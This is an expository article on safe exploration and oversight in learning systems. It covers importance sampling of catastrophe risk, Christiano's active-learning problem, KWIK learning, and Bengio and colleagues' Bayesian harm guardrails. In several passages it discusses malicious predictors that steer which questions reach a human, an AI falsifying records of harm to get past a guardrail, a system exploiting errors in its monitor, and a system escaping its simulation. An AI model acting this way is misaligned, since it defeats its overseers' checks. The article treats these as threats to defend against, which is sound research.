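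A partial failure is just as hard to notice. Suppose the clinic gives no probability to patients with the gene variant and splits its guess evenly between the other two groups. Its estimate of the death rate settles at 0.01%, a tenth of the true value, with a small standard error and no visible sign of the error.

Wrongly giving an event zero probability does more damage when the learner samples from its guess than when it only makes predictions. A forecaster who makes this mistake will at least be surprised if the event happens. A learner that samples from its guess never samples the places where it put zero probability, so it doesn't see the evidence that it was wrong, as with an arm that a bandit learner never tries.

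The learner draws inputs from p to measure rewards, and it gets some protection if it also checks the risk on those inputs. It would find an input that makes up 1% of deployment after about 100 draws. But if the input makes up only one in a million, 3,000 reward trials would miss it 99.7% of the time, and if the arm is certain to cause a catastrophe on that input, the loss is still as large as the most the arm can earn.

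The learner could also replace half of its guess with p, which gives every input that can occur in deployment a nonzero probability of being sampled. For the clinic that neglected the gene variant, a would then be 1,800. For an arm whose overall risk is close to the tolerated 1.1 in a million, a could be nearly two million, which is no better than sampling from p alone.

### The riskless arm

The proof uses the riskless arm to guarantee that the best capped payoff is at least 0. Without this guarantee, the cap can reverse the ranking of two bad arms. Suppose a carmaker must choose between two driving policies that both earn 1, and a = 100, so the cap is 110.

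The first policy has an overall risk of one in 100,000, and the carmaker's guess about where it fails is perfect. Every draw gives a penalty of 10, so its capped payoff is −9. The second policy has an overall risk of one in 1,000, all of it on a single input that has a probability of 1% under the guess. Its true average penalty is 1,000, but 99% of draws give no penalty and the rest give the capped 110, so the sampled average is 1.1 and the capped payoff is −0.1. The carmaker would choose the second policy, which is a hundred times more dangerous, even though both guesses contain a grain of truth.

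*Online Learning 3*, a sequel that drops the fixed input distribution and the separate exploration phase, acknowledges that self-driving cars and spy drones can't avoid catastrophes by staying inert. But the proof only requires some arm to have an average payoff of at least 0, meaning that its reward at least offsets the penalty for its risk, even if it isn't riskless. A driving policy that earns 0.5 with a one-in-ten-million risk of catastrophe per trip has a payoff of 0.4, so it qualifies.

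Christiano makes a similar but stronger assumption, that some policies never cause a catastrophe whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post, points out that this is impossible if the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only by outcomes. For any outcome the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. Shah concludes that one must either restrict the possible environments or let the oracle judge the agent's actions as well. The bandit model restricts the possible environments by fixing p.

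### Harmless trials

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials far more than the number of catastrophes. If the clinic tested the drug on real patients drawn from q̂, about 9% of them would die, compared with 0.1% of patients drawn from p. Reaching the standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take 710 trials and about 64 deaths with q̂, or 81,000 trials and about 81 deaths with p. The method is therefore valuable only in simulation, where no patients die.

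The trials must also show the real risk. Christiano warns that a powerful AI system might take actions that are catastrophic but look inoffensive to a human judge. He therefore wants the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. If the judge misses a catastrophe, the learner records C as zero, which has the same effect as a zero in q̂. Carey adds that the procedure no longer works if the system can escape its simulation, because failures during exploration would then be real.

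Many other learning methods depend on a similar premise. Liaw and Plaut (2026) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theories of sequential decision-making assume every error is recoverable, for example by bounding rewards. When trials can do irreparable damage, the learner needs another source of information about danger. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) let the learner query a mentor a limited number of times.

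## How does choosing what to query relate to sampling from that guess?

Choosing what to query and sampling from the guess q̂ are two ways of deciding where to look for errors. A learner that chooses its queries usually looks where its hypotheses disagree, while one that samples from q̂ looks where it expects danger. If the truth has prior weight w, either method may need about 1/w checks to find the error that matters.

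### Christiano's active-learning problem

In active learning, the learner chooses which answers to see. Paul Christiano posed a version in which a system answers N = 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a human would say, but the human has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction isn't acceptably good, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible.

Christiano assumes some good-enough predictor exists. On any sequence of answers, the total log loss of the system's predictor is at most R = 10 bits (6.9 nats) above that of the good-enough one. He also assumes that a day goes well whenever the expected log loss of the system's predictor on that day's questions is less than 1 bit above the good-enough predictor's.

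A Bayesian mixture meets the 10-bit condition if the good-enough predictor is one of its hypotheses and has prior weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. This follows from the bound that holds relative to any hypothesis, true or not. Christiano's assumption is therefore a form of the grain-of-truth assumption that requires a good-enough hypothesis rather than a true one.

Suppose the system picks the question for the human at random. On a bad day, the predictor's expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit too high, so a random question accounts for at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. The predictor can lose at most 10 bits in total on the questions whose answers it sees. If it doesn't make up for its losses by beating the good-enough predictor on other days, there can be about 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, which is more than 2,700 years.

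Christiano wants a bound that doesn't depend on N because he has a harder version of the problem in mind. In one example, a user asks how many 100-bit primes there are, and the system splits this into how many start with 0 and how many start with 1, then splits each of those again. Splitting up to 100 levels deep gives about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible questions, and one bad answer deep in the tree can make the answer to the original question wrong.

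### Why about 1,000 bad days may be unavoidable

Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. His worst case has many equally probable hypotheses, each with one idiosyncratic prediction. Suppose there are 1,024. The first predicts that the human will answer "yes" to every question. Each of the others predicts a "no" to a different question and a "yes" to the rest. All these questions come up every day.

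If the human would say "no" to question 700, the predictor keeps predicting "yes" for that question until somebody asks it. A "yes" to any other question eliminates only one hypothesis, so finding the exception takes up to 1,023 queries, and nearly every day until then is bad. The predictor's log loss still stays within its limit. The first "yes" adds only 0.0014 bits, and the whole search adds 10 bits. If every question split the remaining hypotheses in half instead, ten queries would be enough.

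In this example the floor is 2ᴿ. Christiano's general floor is the smaller of 2ᴿ and N, because a day with N questions allows at most N idiosyncratic predictions.

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) discusses the same structure. If each of n hypotheses marks a different one of n points as positive, any learner needs a number of queries proportional to n in the worst case. The relevant measure is the star number, the largest number of points for which the hypotheses include a central hypothesis and, for each point, another that differs from it at that point and at none of the others. Christiano's worst case has a star number of 1,023.

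The star number matters most when the learner has to choose from a given pool of questions. Christiano would also allow the system to make up its own questions, which sometimes helps a lot. Suppose n towns lie on a circle, and each hypothesis is a straight line that cuts off one town as dangerous. If the learner can ask only about towns, it may have to ask about nearly all of them. But it could also ask about a point far east of the circle. That point is on the dangerous side only if the line cuts off a town in the eastern half, so each such query halves the candidates.

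Wang and Dughmi use lines in the plane as their main example of this exponential improvement. They also give intervals on a line as an example where invented questions don't help. A very short interval around one point doesn't affect the answer anywhere else. Christiano's floor therefore applies to hypotheses whose unusual answers are unrelated to their other answers, and known structure could lower it.

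### Querying the most contentious question

A learner that can see its hypotheses and their weights can get close to the floor. Suppose each hypothesis predicts one definite answer to every question, and one of them, with prior weight w, always predicts the human correctly. The learner answers each question with the prediction that has the most weight behind it. Each day it queries the most contentious question, meaning the one with the most weight behind answers other than the leading one. The argument uses the original prior weights, without rescaling:

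1. On a bad day, the true hypothesis disagrees with the learner's answer to some question. The other answers to that question have a total weight of at least w, so the same holds for the most contentious question.
2. If the leading answer to the queried question is right, all the hypotheses behind the other answers drop out. Their total weight is at least w.
3. If the leading answer is wrong, the hypotheses behind it drop out. They weigh at least as much as those behind the right answer, which include the true one, so this also removes at least w.

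Every bad day therefore removes at least w of the total weight. The weights add up to 1 and the true hypothesis is never removed, so there are at most 1/w − 1 bad days, or 1,023 when w = 2⁻¹⁰. This bound doesn't depend on the number of questions per day. A single disagreement among 100,000 questions is enough, whereas a random query would find it only once in 100,000 days on average.

### Opaque predictors

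The argument fails for a predictor that reports only its forecasts, as a neural network typically does. Suppose such a predictor gives "yes" a probability of 50% on two questions. On the first, every hypothesis implicit in the predictor might be that the human will answer by tossing a coin. On the second, hypotheses with half the weight might make "yes" certain, and the rest might make "no" certain. An answer to the first question then leaves the weights unchanged, while an answer to the second rules out the hypotheses that held half the weight. The forecasts alone don't show which question is which.

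Christiano considered having the predictor generate questions it expects to answer poorly. If it does answer them poorly, training makes rapid progress. If it answers them well but would have answered some other question poorly, it still learns something about where its errors are, though progress may be exponentially slower.

Judging what counts as a poor answer is difficult. If someone asks the human to pick a number from 1 to 1,000 at random, every predictor loses about 10 bits, including the good-enough one, and the system learns nothing from the answer. The relevant measure is the gap between the loss of the system's predictor and that of the good-enough one, but Christiano knew of no way to estimate this gap from the system's predictor alone. He added that none of the standard criteria for choosing queries seemed to work in the worst case.

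He wanted worst-case guarantees because some errors could be adversarial. In one of his examples, the predictor assigns 50% probability to the hypothesis that its observations come from a simulation whose operator wants to mislead it. This hypothesis might differ from the honest one in only a few strategically chosen situations. One human answer in any of these situations would refute it, so the only difficulty is finding such a situation.

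### From a prior weight to the constant a

*Online Learning 2* describes the assumption that q̂ is at least q/a as similar to the one in Christiano's post on active learning, without working out the connection. As with the clinic's averaged maps of the danger, a guess that weights candidate risk distributions q₁, q₂ and so on by prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on has a = 1/w, where w is the weight of the true q. For every input x,

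q̂(x) = w₁ · q₁(x) + w₂ · q₂(x) + … ≥ w · q(x),

because none of the terms is negative.

Conversely, if q̂ is at least q/a everywhere, then q̂ − q/a is never negative and we can rescale it into a probability distribution. The guess is therefore a mixture with weight 1/a on the truth, even if nobody built it that way. The clinic's original guess, with a = 9, is one ninth the true risk distribution and eight ninths a distribution that gives 44% to the kidney patients and 56% to patients with neither kidney disease nor the gene variant.

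Taylor interpreted the assumption this way in a talk that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, published as the blog post *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). In her version, a learner has a prior Q over ways of labelling inputs, and Q gives everything at least 1/k of the probability that an unknown better prior P gives it. On her reading, the learner's beliefs can be split into components, one of which is right, and the learner should do well without knowing which one.

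To compare the two methods, let w be 2⁻¹⁰ and suppose that each input either certainly causes a catastrophe or certainly doesn't, so C is 0 or 1. As in Christiano's simple test of an arm, each draw from q̂ exposes a dangerous arm with probability at least 1/a, here 1/1,024. The learner needs at most 1,024 draws on average to expose the arm, and at most about 3,070 for a 95% chance of exposing it. Christiano's floor, 2ᴿ, is also 1,024.

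The agreement arises because drawing from the mixture is the same as first picking one of the candidate distributions at random according to its weight, then drawing an input from it. The learner picks the true distribution about once in 1,024 draws, and any input drawn from it is catastrophic.

The resemblance is closer still if the learner updates its guess, which the learner in *Online Learning 2* doesn't do. When C is 0 or 1, a candidate gives positive probability only to inputs that are catastrophic under that candidate. A harmless draw therefore rules out at least the candidate it came from, just as each of Christiano's queries removes at least one hypothesis. With 1,024 equally weighted candidates, the learner either finds a catastrophe within 1,024 draws or eliminates every candidate. If the grain-of-truth assumption holds for every arm that has any risk, eliminating every candidate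 shows that this arm has none.

But Christiano's 1,024 is a count of days on which the system has already given people bad answers, while Taylor's number is a count of trials in which catastrophes do no harm. The learner must repeat those trials for every arm it tests. Taylor's number also covers only exposing a dangerous arm. The capped-penalty theorem, which trades risk against reward, has a published bound that grows with a².

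The weight of 2⁻¹⁰ is also generous. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* is a forum post about a learner that imitates a human and asks for help when plausible models disagree. A commenter on the post described nearly the same hard case as Christiano's and guessed that the correct model of a human probably has a prior weight below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Neither method would ever finish with a weight that small.

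### Disagreement and danger

The methods can behave quite differently. Suppose the clinic gives equal weight to two hypotheses about its new drug. Under both, patients with the gene variant have a 90% risk of death. The drug reacts with a rarely used blood thinner only under the first hypothesis.

| Patients | Share of all patients (p) | Risk, first hypothesis | Risk, second hypothesis | Disagreement | Chance of a draw (q̂) |
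|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the gene variant | 0.1% | 90% | 90% | None | 99.5% |
| On the blood thinner | 0.001% | 90% | 0 | 90 points | 0.5% |
| All others | 99.899% | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

A clinic that queries by disagreement asks about the blood thinner immediately and never about the gene variant. A clinic that samples from q̂ uses nearly all its trials on the gene variant, and after 100 draws there is still a 61% chance that it hasn't tested any patient on the blood thinner.

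If one of the two hypotheses is true, neither omission does much harm at first. The first clinic doesn't need to ask about the gene variant because both hypotheses are right about it. The second clinic neglects patients who account for at most 1% of the deaths, so its estimate of the drug's overall risk is nearly correct.

Under the first hypothesis, once the clinic stops prescribing the drug to patients with the gene variant, all the remaining deaths are among patients on the blood thinner. The new policy is a different arm with its own risk distribution. If the clinic kept drawing from the old guess, it would keep testing patients who no longer get the drug. With a new guess, it would test the patients on the blood thinner first.

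If both hypotheses are wrong about the gene variant, sampling has the advantage. Suppose a common antidote protects these patients. The sampling clinic discovers this after a few simulated trials. The querying clinic never does, because its hypotheses share the error, so it keeps withholding a useful drug.

Neither method would find a danger among "all others". These patients are safe under every hypothesis, so there is no disagreement to resolve and no expected danger to sample. Only trials on ordinary patients drawn from p could reveal the error, and doing so would take a long time if the danger is rare.

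### Checking for catastrophes during use

In *Online Learning 3*, the sequel to *Online Learning 2*, the learner also chooses where to look by expected danger, but it has to check arms while it is in use. At each of T steps, the learner chooses probabilities for the arms. An adversary who sees these probabilities then sets every arm's reward and risk for that step, and the learner draws an arm. With probability s, the checking probability, it inspects the arm's reward and risk and earns nothing. Otherwise it deploys the arm and earns the payoff without seeing it. Regret is the total payoff of the best single arm, deployed at every step, minus the learner's total payoff.

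The ideal checking probability for an arm with risk C is

s = min(C / (zτ), 1),

where z is the largest penalty the learner is prepared to face, in units of reward. With τ at one in a million and z = 10, the learner checks an arm with a risk of one in ten million 1% of the time and an arm with a risk of one in a million 10% of the time. If the risk is one in 100,000 or more, it always checks, so it never deploys the arm at that step. The learner can therefore cap penalties at z when it compares arms, because it would never incur a larger one in deployment. This is why its regret doesn't depend on τ.

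The learner doesn't know C, so it uses estimates of the ideal checking probabilities. Each estimate must be at least as high as the ideal probability, and the sum of the estimates over all the steps must be at most H times the sum of the ideal probabilities. If we divide each estimate by the sum of the estimates, we get a guess about when the danger occurs. This guess gives each step at least 1/H of its share of the sum of the ideal probabilities, so it satisfies the risk form of the grain of truth with a = H.

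But the assumption requires much more than a rough guess. An estimate that is never too low is a ceiling on the arm's risk at every step, and the learner must announce its checking probabilities before the adversary sets the risks. If the learner plays only riskless arms, the ideal is zero at every step, so every estimate must be exactly zero and the learner would already know that those arms are safe. The post concedes that such estimates would be very difficult to get.

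The learner chooses among arms using Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits whose rewards an adversary controls. It feeds Exp3 the capped payoffs from checked steps, divided by the checking probability to make up for the unchecked steps. To keep this correction from becoming too large, it always checks with probability at least γ. The post sets γ to T^(−1/6) and z to T^(1/6), and concludes that regret and the number of checks both grow like T^(5/6). Regret per step and the fraction of steps checked therefore go to zero as T grows.

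The constants make this result much weaker than it looks. For K arms, Exp3 contributes

2(z + 1)/γ · √((e − 1) · K · ln K · T)

to the bound on regret. With K = 10 and T = 10⁶, z is 10 and γ is 0.1, so the first factor is 220. The square root is about 6,290, which makes the term about 1.38 million. A learner that checked at every step would earn nothing, but its regret would be at most a million, because no arm can earn more than 1 per step. At this length, then, the theorem guarantees less than never deploying anything. The Exp3 term falls below T only after about 6 million steps, and below a tenth of T only after about 4 trillion.

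The proof also leaves out some of the checks. It first bounds the sum of the estimates by

(H/z) · (2α + Exp3 term + T),

where α allows for sampling error. It then applies the same bound to the sum of the actual checking probabilities. But the actual probability is the estimate or γ, whichever is larger, so the sum can be up to γT higher. With T = 10⁶, H = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the published formula allows about 301,000 checks, and the base rate can add another 100,000.

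This omission doesn't change the order of growth, because γT is itself T^(5/6). The regret bound needs the same correction, since every check gives up a step's payoff. The post describes its bounds as very loose and expresses hope for something closer to T^(2/3), so the theorem is best read as evidence that both quantities can grow more slowly than time, without relying on the numbers.

### Asking only when hypotheses disagree

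Other methods also decide whether to ask as each question arrives, but base the decision on disagreement. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK learning, in which the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know" and see the answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and the probability of failure must stay below δ. An adversary may choose the questions, but the truth must be among the learner's hypotheses.

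When the answers contain no noise and there are finitely many hypotheses, the learner predicts if all the hypotheses that fit the answers so far agree, and otherwise queries. Each query eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with 1,024 hypotheses it queries at most 1,023 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to prevent it. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups of guests but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs fewer than 380 queries to predict every fight.

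A learner that must never be wrong may need many queries. Suppose a patient reacts to a drug only if he has every condition in an unknown subset of n conditions. A learner that may guess can predict "no reaction" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most n + 1 times. According to Li and colleagues, a KWIK learner, which must never be wrong, may need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries. When a missed reaction is fatal, however, the learner can't risk guessing "no reaction".

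Noise also increases the number of queries needed. Their rule requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses to learn a coin's bias to within ε. With δ = 0.05, that is about 740 tosses for ε = 0.05, but about 1.8 trillion to measure a risk to within one in a million. The second number is so large partly because the rule relies on a general-purpose inequality that ignores the low variance of rare events. By the rule of three, 3 million tosses without a single head would put the probability of heads below one in a million with 95% confidence.

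In her talk, Taylor named the realizability assumption as one of KWIK learning's main problems, because the actual universe won't be among the hypotheses the learner can store. A KWIK learner can detect this if the answers to its queries eventually rule out every hypothesis. But if all its hypotheses make the same mistake, it confidently predicts the wrong answer instead of querying. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* adds that it is hard to show that KWIK learning works for anything more complicated than a small finite set of hypotheses or a class of linear predictors.

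Arbital also warns that a learner looking for the most ambiguous questions may ask the human "weird" ones. This could be dangerous if some of the hypotheses are malicious. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Taylor considers a set of predictors of which one is good and the rest may be arbitrarily evil. If the system searches for disagreement, an evil predictor can make it ask the human a question of the predictor's choice by disagreeing about that question.

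Taylor's remedy is to wait for questions to arise naturally. The system asks the human only if predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly about the current question, and it then scores all of them on the answer. An evil predictor can still wait for a question that suits it, but it can't write the question. The system may also have to stop and ask at a bad moment. As a partial solution, Taylor suggests predicting which questions will come up and asking about contentious ones in advance. She wants the search for these questions to be weak, so that it can't find ones that the predictors have highly optimized.

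Sampling from q̂ has a similar weakness when q̂ is a mixture, because every component supplies some of the inputs. A malicious component with a weight of 1% would generate about 1% of the test cases that the overseers have to judge, so its weight at least limits its influence. But under a rule that always picks the most contentious question, a predictor with almost no weight could determine the question every day once the others agreed about everything else.

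The number of queries can fall far below 1/w if only malicious hypotheses are a concern. A reply in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* sketches a way to do this for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose malicious hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most m, and the learner discards every hypothesis with less weight than w. The learner answers "yes" if the surviving hypotheses that predict "yes" outweigh those that predict "no" by more than m, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts "no". It applies the same rule to "no" and queries in all other cases.

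Whenever the learner answers, removing the malicious hypotheses would not change its answer. While the surviving prior weight is much larger than m, the learner queries only when the two sides are nearly balanced, so each query removes about half of that weight. Once it is not, each query removes at least one hypothesis of weight w or more. The learner therefore makes roughly log₂(1/m) + m/w queries in total. With w = 2⁻¹⁰ and m = 1%, that is about 17 queries, compared with up to 1,023 when the learner queries at every disagreement.

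This saving depends on the premise that harmless hypotheses lead to safe answers even when they are wrong. The reply's author called this premise plausible but wanted to see it justified. The ratio m/w is also unknown. A commenter on the sketch agreed that it settles the number of queries when the human's answers are deterministic, but saw a significant probability that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the rule useless.

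### Importance-weighted active learning

One method combines querying by disagreement with the reweighting that Taylor's bandit learner uses. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), the learner queries each incoming example with a certain probability. If that probability is 10%, an answer counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar examples that the learner didn't query. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that the weighted estimate of a hypothesis's error is right on average under any query rule that never sets the probability to zero.

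Estimates that are right on average can still be far off if single answers can count very heavily. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true losses if the query probability never falls below some fixed minimum. Like the constant 1/a in the risk form, this minimum keeps the corrections from becoming too large.

Their main rule doesn't need a fixed minimum query probability. The learner keeps the hypotheses whose estimated loss is close to the lowest. For each new example, it sets the query probability to the largest difference in loss that any two of these hypotheses could have on it. If they could differ by at most 0.02, the learner queries with a probability of 2%. If it does query, the answer counts 50 times, so the weighted difference in loss is at most 50 × 0.02 = 1. A rarely queried example therefore can't distort the comparison between two surviving hypotheses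 by much.

Sampling from q̂ works for the same reason. An importance-sampled estimate has low variance when the learner draws inputs roughly in proportion to how much each one contributes to the quantity being estimated. For an arm's overall risk, that means drawing from something close to q. To tell which of two hypotheses has the lower loss, the learner needs examples on which their losses differ. Whether to query by danger or by disagreement depends on whether the learner wants to measure a risk or compare hypotheses.

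Beygelzimer and colleagues don't assume that any hypothesis is perfect, so their learner doesn't need a grain of truth, though it makes more queries as a result. If the best hypothesis has an average loss of L, the learner makes roughly L · T + √(T · ln |H|) queries in T steps under suitable conditions, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses, a million examples and a best hypothesis that is wrong 5% of the time, it makes about 53,000 queries. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that no active learner can avoid the term proportional to L · T.

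Their guarantee also assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1. If a catastrophe has a loss of 1 and is a million times worse than an ordinary error, the ordinary error has a loss of one millionth. After a million examples, with 1,024 hypotheses and a 5% chance of failure, the hypothesis the learner chooses may still have an average loss up to 0.038 above that of the best one. Under this guarantee, the learner could therefore choose a hypothesis that causes a catastrophe on 3% of all inputs.

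## Can the assumption bound the probability of harm?

A learner whose beliefs contain a grain of truth can compute an upper limit on the true probability of harm at any confidence level below 100%. To do so, it must account for every hypothesis that could still be true. To identify those hypotheses, it needs a lower bound on the prior weight of the true one. When that weight is small, the limit is often too high to be useful.

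### A floor for the truth's posterior weight

With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true environment never falls below δ times its prior weight w. The proof uses the likelihood ratio Z = ξ(x)/μ(x) from the theorem on merging. By Bayes' rule, the true environment's posterior weight is w/Z, so it falls below δ · w only if Z rises above 1/δ. Z starts at 1 and is never expected to grow, so the probability that it ever rises above 1/δ is at most δ.

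1. Suppose somebody buys Z for 1 at the start and sells it as soon as it reaches 1/δ.
2. If Z ever reaches 1/δ with probability P, the sale brings in at least P/δ on average.
3. Nobody can profit on average from a fair game, so P/δ is at most 1, and P is at most δ.

This is Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's 1939 work. It holds even when the observations depend on one another and on what the learner does. Liu and Li's result about Thompson sampling uses the same property of the truth's weight, but the floor holds however the learner chooses its actions.

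If w is 10⁻³ and δ is 0.01, the floor is 10⁻⁵. For 99% confidence, a learner must therefore consider every hypothesis with a posterior weight above 10⁻⁵, and nearly 100,000 hypotheses can exceed that weight at once.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example to show that no general argument can raise the floor by much. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 10⁻³ and gives the first observation a 1% chance of being a 1. Its only rival puts that chance at 100%, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If a 1 appears, the true hypothesis's weight drops to about 10⁻⁵ and stays there.

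### From the floor to a limit on harm

Bengio and colleagues want to use such results in a guardrail, a check that blocks an AI system's proposed action if its risk of harm may be too high. They imagine a committee of experts in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule that member. If it adopts the highest risk estimate from any member, it can't underestimate the true risk, but one alarmist can block everything. A Bayesian committee can ignore members whose theories the data have made implausible.

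When the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the rule picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and implied risk. Once there are enough data, the true hypothesis has a higher posterior weight than any other. Any hypothesis that implies a lower risk than the true one then has a smaller product, so the rule can't pick it. From then on, the chosen hypothesis never understates the risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.

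For example, the clinic gave its three hypotheses about the new drug prior weights of 90% for "never kills", 9% for "one in 1,000" and 1% for "one in 100". The rule first picks "one in 100", but switches to "one in 1,000" after 12 patients have survived. If the true rate is one in 100, there is an 89% chance that the first 12 patients all survive, in which case the clinic underestimates the risk tenfold until patients begin to die.

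When the data may depend on the past, Bengio and colleagues use the floor instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is at every step no greater than

the largest product of posterior weight and stated risk, divided by δ · w.

This follows because the truth's product is one of the candidates, and dividing it by the truth's posterior weight gives the true risk. The learner doesn't know that weight but can divide by its floor, δ · w, instead. This floor is usually tiny, though. With w = 10⁻³ and δ = 0.01, a single hypothesis with a posterior weight of 1% and a risk of one in 1,000 under it is enough to bring the limit to 100%.

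A second bound avoids the division. The learner ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The combined weight is never more than 1, so every hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least α is on this shortlist. If α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth stays on the shortlist at every step. The highest risk under any shortlisted hypothesis is then an upper limit on the true risk.

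The table applies all these rules to the clinic with δ = 5%. The clinic doesn't know which of its hypotheses is true, so it uses the smallest prior weight, 1%, which makes δ · w equal to 0.0005.

| Patients so far, all alive | Average over hypotheses | Rule for independent data | Limit with division by δ · w | Highest risk on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019% | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.012% | 0.1% | 17% | 1% |
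| 500 | 0.006% | 0.1% | 11% | 0.1% |

The hypothesis of a 1-in-100 risk leaves the shortlist after about 300 patients in a row survive. If the true risk is 1 in 100, the chance of 300 survivals in a row is just under 5%, which is almost the most the guarantee allows. If the drug is harmless, the clinic treats it as a 1% risk for about 300 patients and as a 0.1% risk for thousands more.

The shortlist also helps with a problem about records of harm. Suppose one hypothesis predicts whether harm occurs, another predicts whether somebody records harm, and they otherwise agree. No data can separate the two as long as the records are accurate. An AI system might then falsify the records, which would not be harmful under the second hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues note that with a small enough α, both hypotheses are very likely to stay on the shortlist while the records are accurate. If tampering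 is harmful under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt. It may not block later ones, because once the records are false they become evidence against the right hypothesis.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each present or absent at random, and a hidden list of the same kind determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of features it shares with the hidden list, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible hidden lists, so its beliefs contain a grain of truth. It tends to choose arms with a higher expected reward.

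If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the best arm's average reward in a typical episode, about 4. High rewards are therefore dangerous, which Bengio and colleagues compare to a company whose profits conflict with safety. An arm with an average reward of 2 explodes in about 2% of plays, and one with an average of 4 in about half. An episode also ends after 25 plays or if the guardrail blocks every arm.

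The experiment included 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails, which block an arm if its estimated risk exceeds a set limit. One guardrail used the true risk instead of an estimate. It almost eliminated deaths with a low limit, but deaths were common with a limit of 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 plays gives a 93% chance of death, even when the risk of each play is estimated correctly. The guardrail that averages over the hypotheses had no deaths with low limits and frequent deaths with higher ones.

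The shortlist's results depended mostly on α. With α near 1, the shortlist contained little more than the leading hypothesis, so the guardrail rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With values in between, it performed about as well as averaging, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the shortlist with a low α, although the rule's assumptions don't hold in this experiment.

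The false alarms result from the design. If α is below 1/1,024, every hidden list is on the shortlist at the start, including the one on which all ten features count. Under that hypothesis, an arm's average reward is its number of features. With a limit of 10%, the guardrail then blocks every arm that has three or more features, although a typical arm has five. In about 57% of episodes, it blocks all ten arms and the episode ends before the first play. Averaging over the hypotheses allows arms with up to four features, so the agent nearly always has at least one arm to play.

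The guarantee applies only to these very cautious settings. Under the theorem, the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, so 95% confidence requires an α of at most about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001. In a separate test without explosions or blocking, estimates at larger values of α were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually gave too low an estimate.

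Bengio and colleagues list false alarms among their open problems. Some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and there is no known bound on how much this hampers the agent. Computing the shortlist is also much harder than approximating the posterior. If a neural network makes the estimates, the system that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

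### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A mentor known to be safe could show the agent which of the dangers it considers possible are not real. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that sometimes lets such a mentor act in its place. At each step, the agent collects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across these hypotheses, where value is average future reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

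Suppose the old drug has a value of 0.6 under every hypothesis. The new drug has a value of 0.9 under a hypothesis with 90% of the weight, 0.1 under one with 8% and 0 under one with 2%. The new drug has the higher expected value, about 0.82. But an agent with β = 95% considers only the first two hypotheses and values the new drug at 0.1, the lower of its values under those two, so it prescribes the old one.

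Such an agent would never discover that the new drug is good, so it needs the mentor. To decide whether to query, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random from its beliefs. It calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were true, and queries if that exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount. If it draws the hypotheses that the new drug is good and that the mentor prescribes it, the mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.6. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent then queries with probability 15%. It also queries whenever its worst-case value is 0.

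Cohen and Hutter prove that if the environment and the mentor's policy both have positive prior weight, then with probability one the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's, and the query probability goes to zero. These theorems give no rate, so they don't bound the number of queries or show how that number depends on w.

The safety theorem does depend on w. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Cohen and Hutter consider a hypothesis, with prior weight v, that matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. This is the same device as the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, but here it protects the agent.

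1. Until E happens, the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the truth, so its weight stays a constant fraction of the truth's. By the floor, it therefore stays above δ · v at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. The hypotheses that the agent ignores have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. If 1 − β is no more than δ · v, the agent is always heeding the hell hypothesis.
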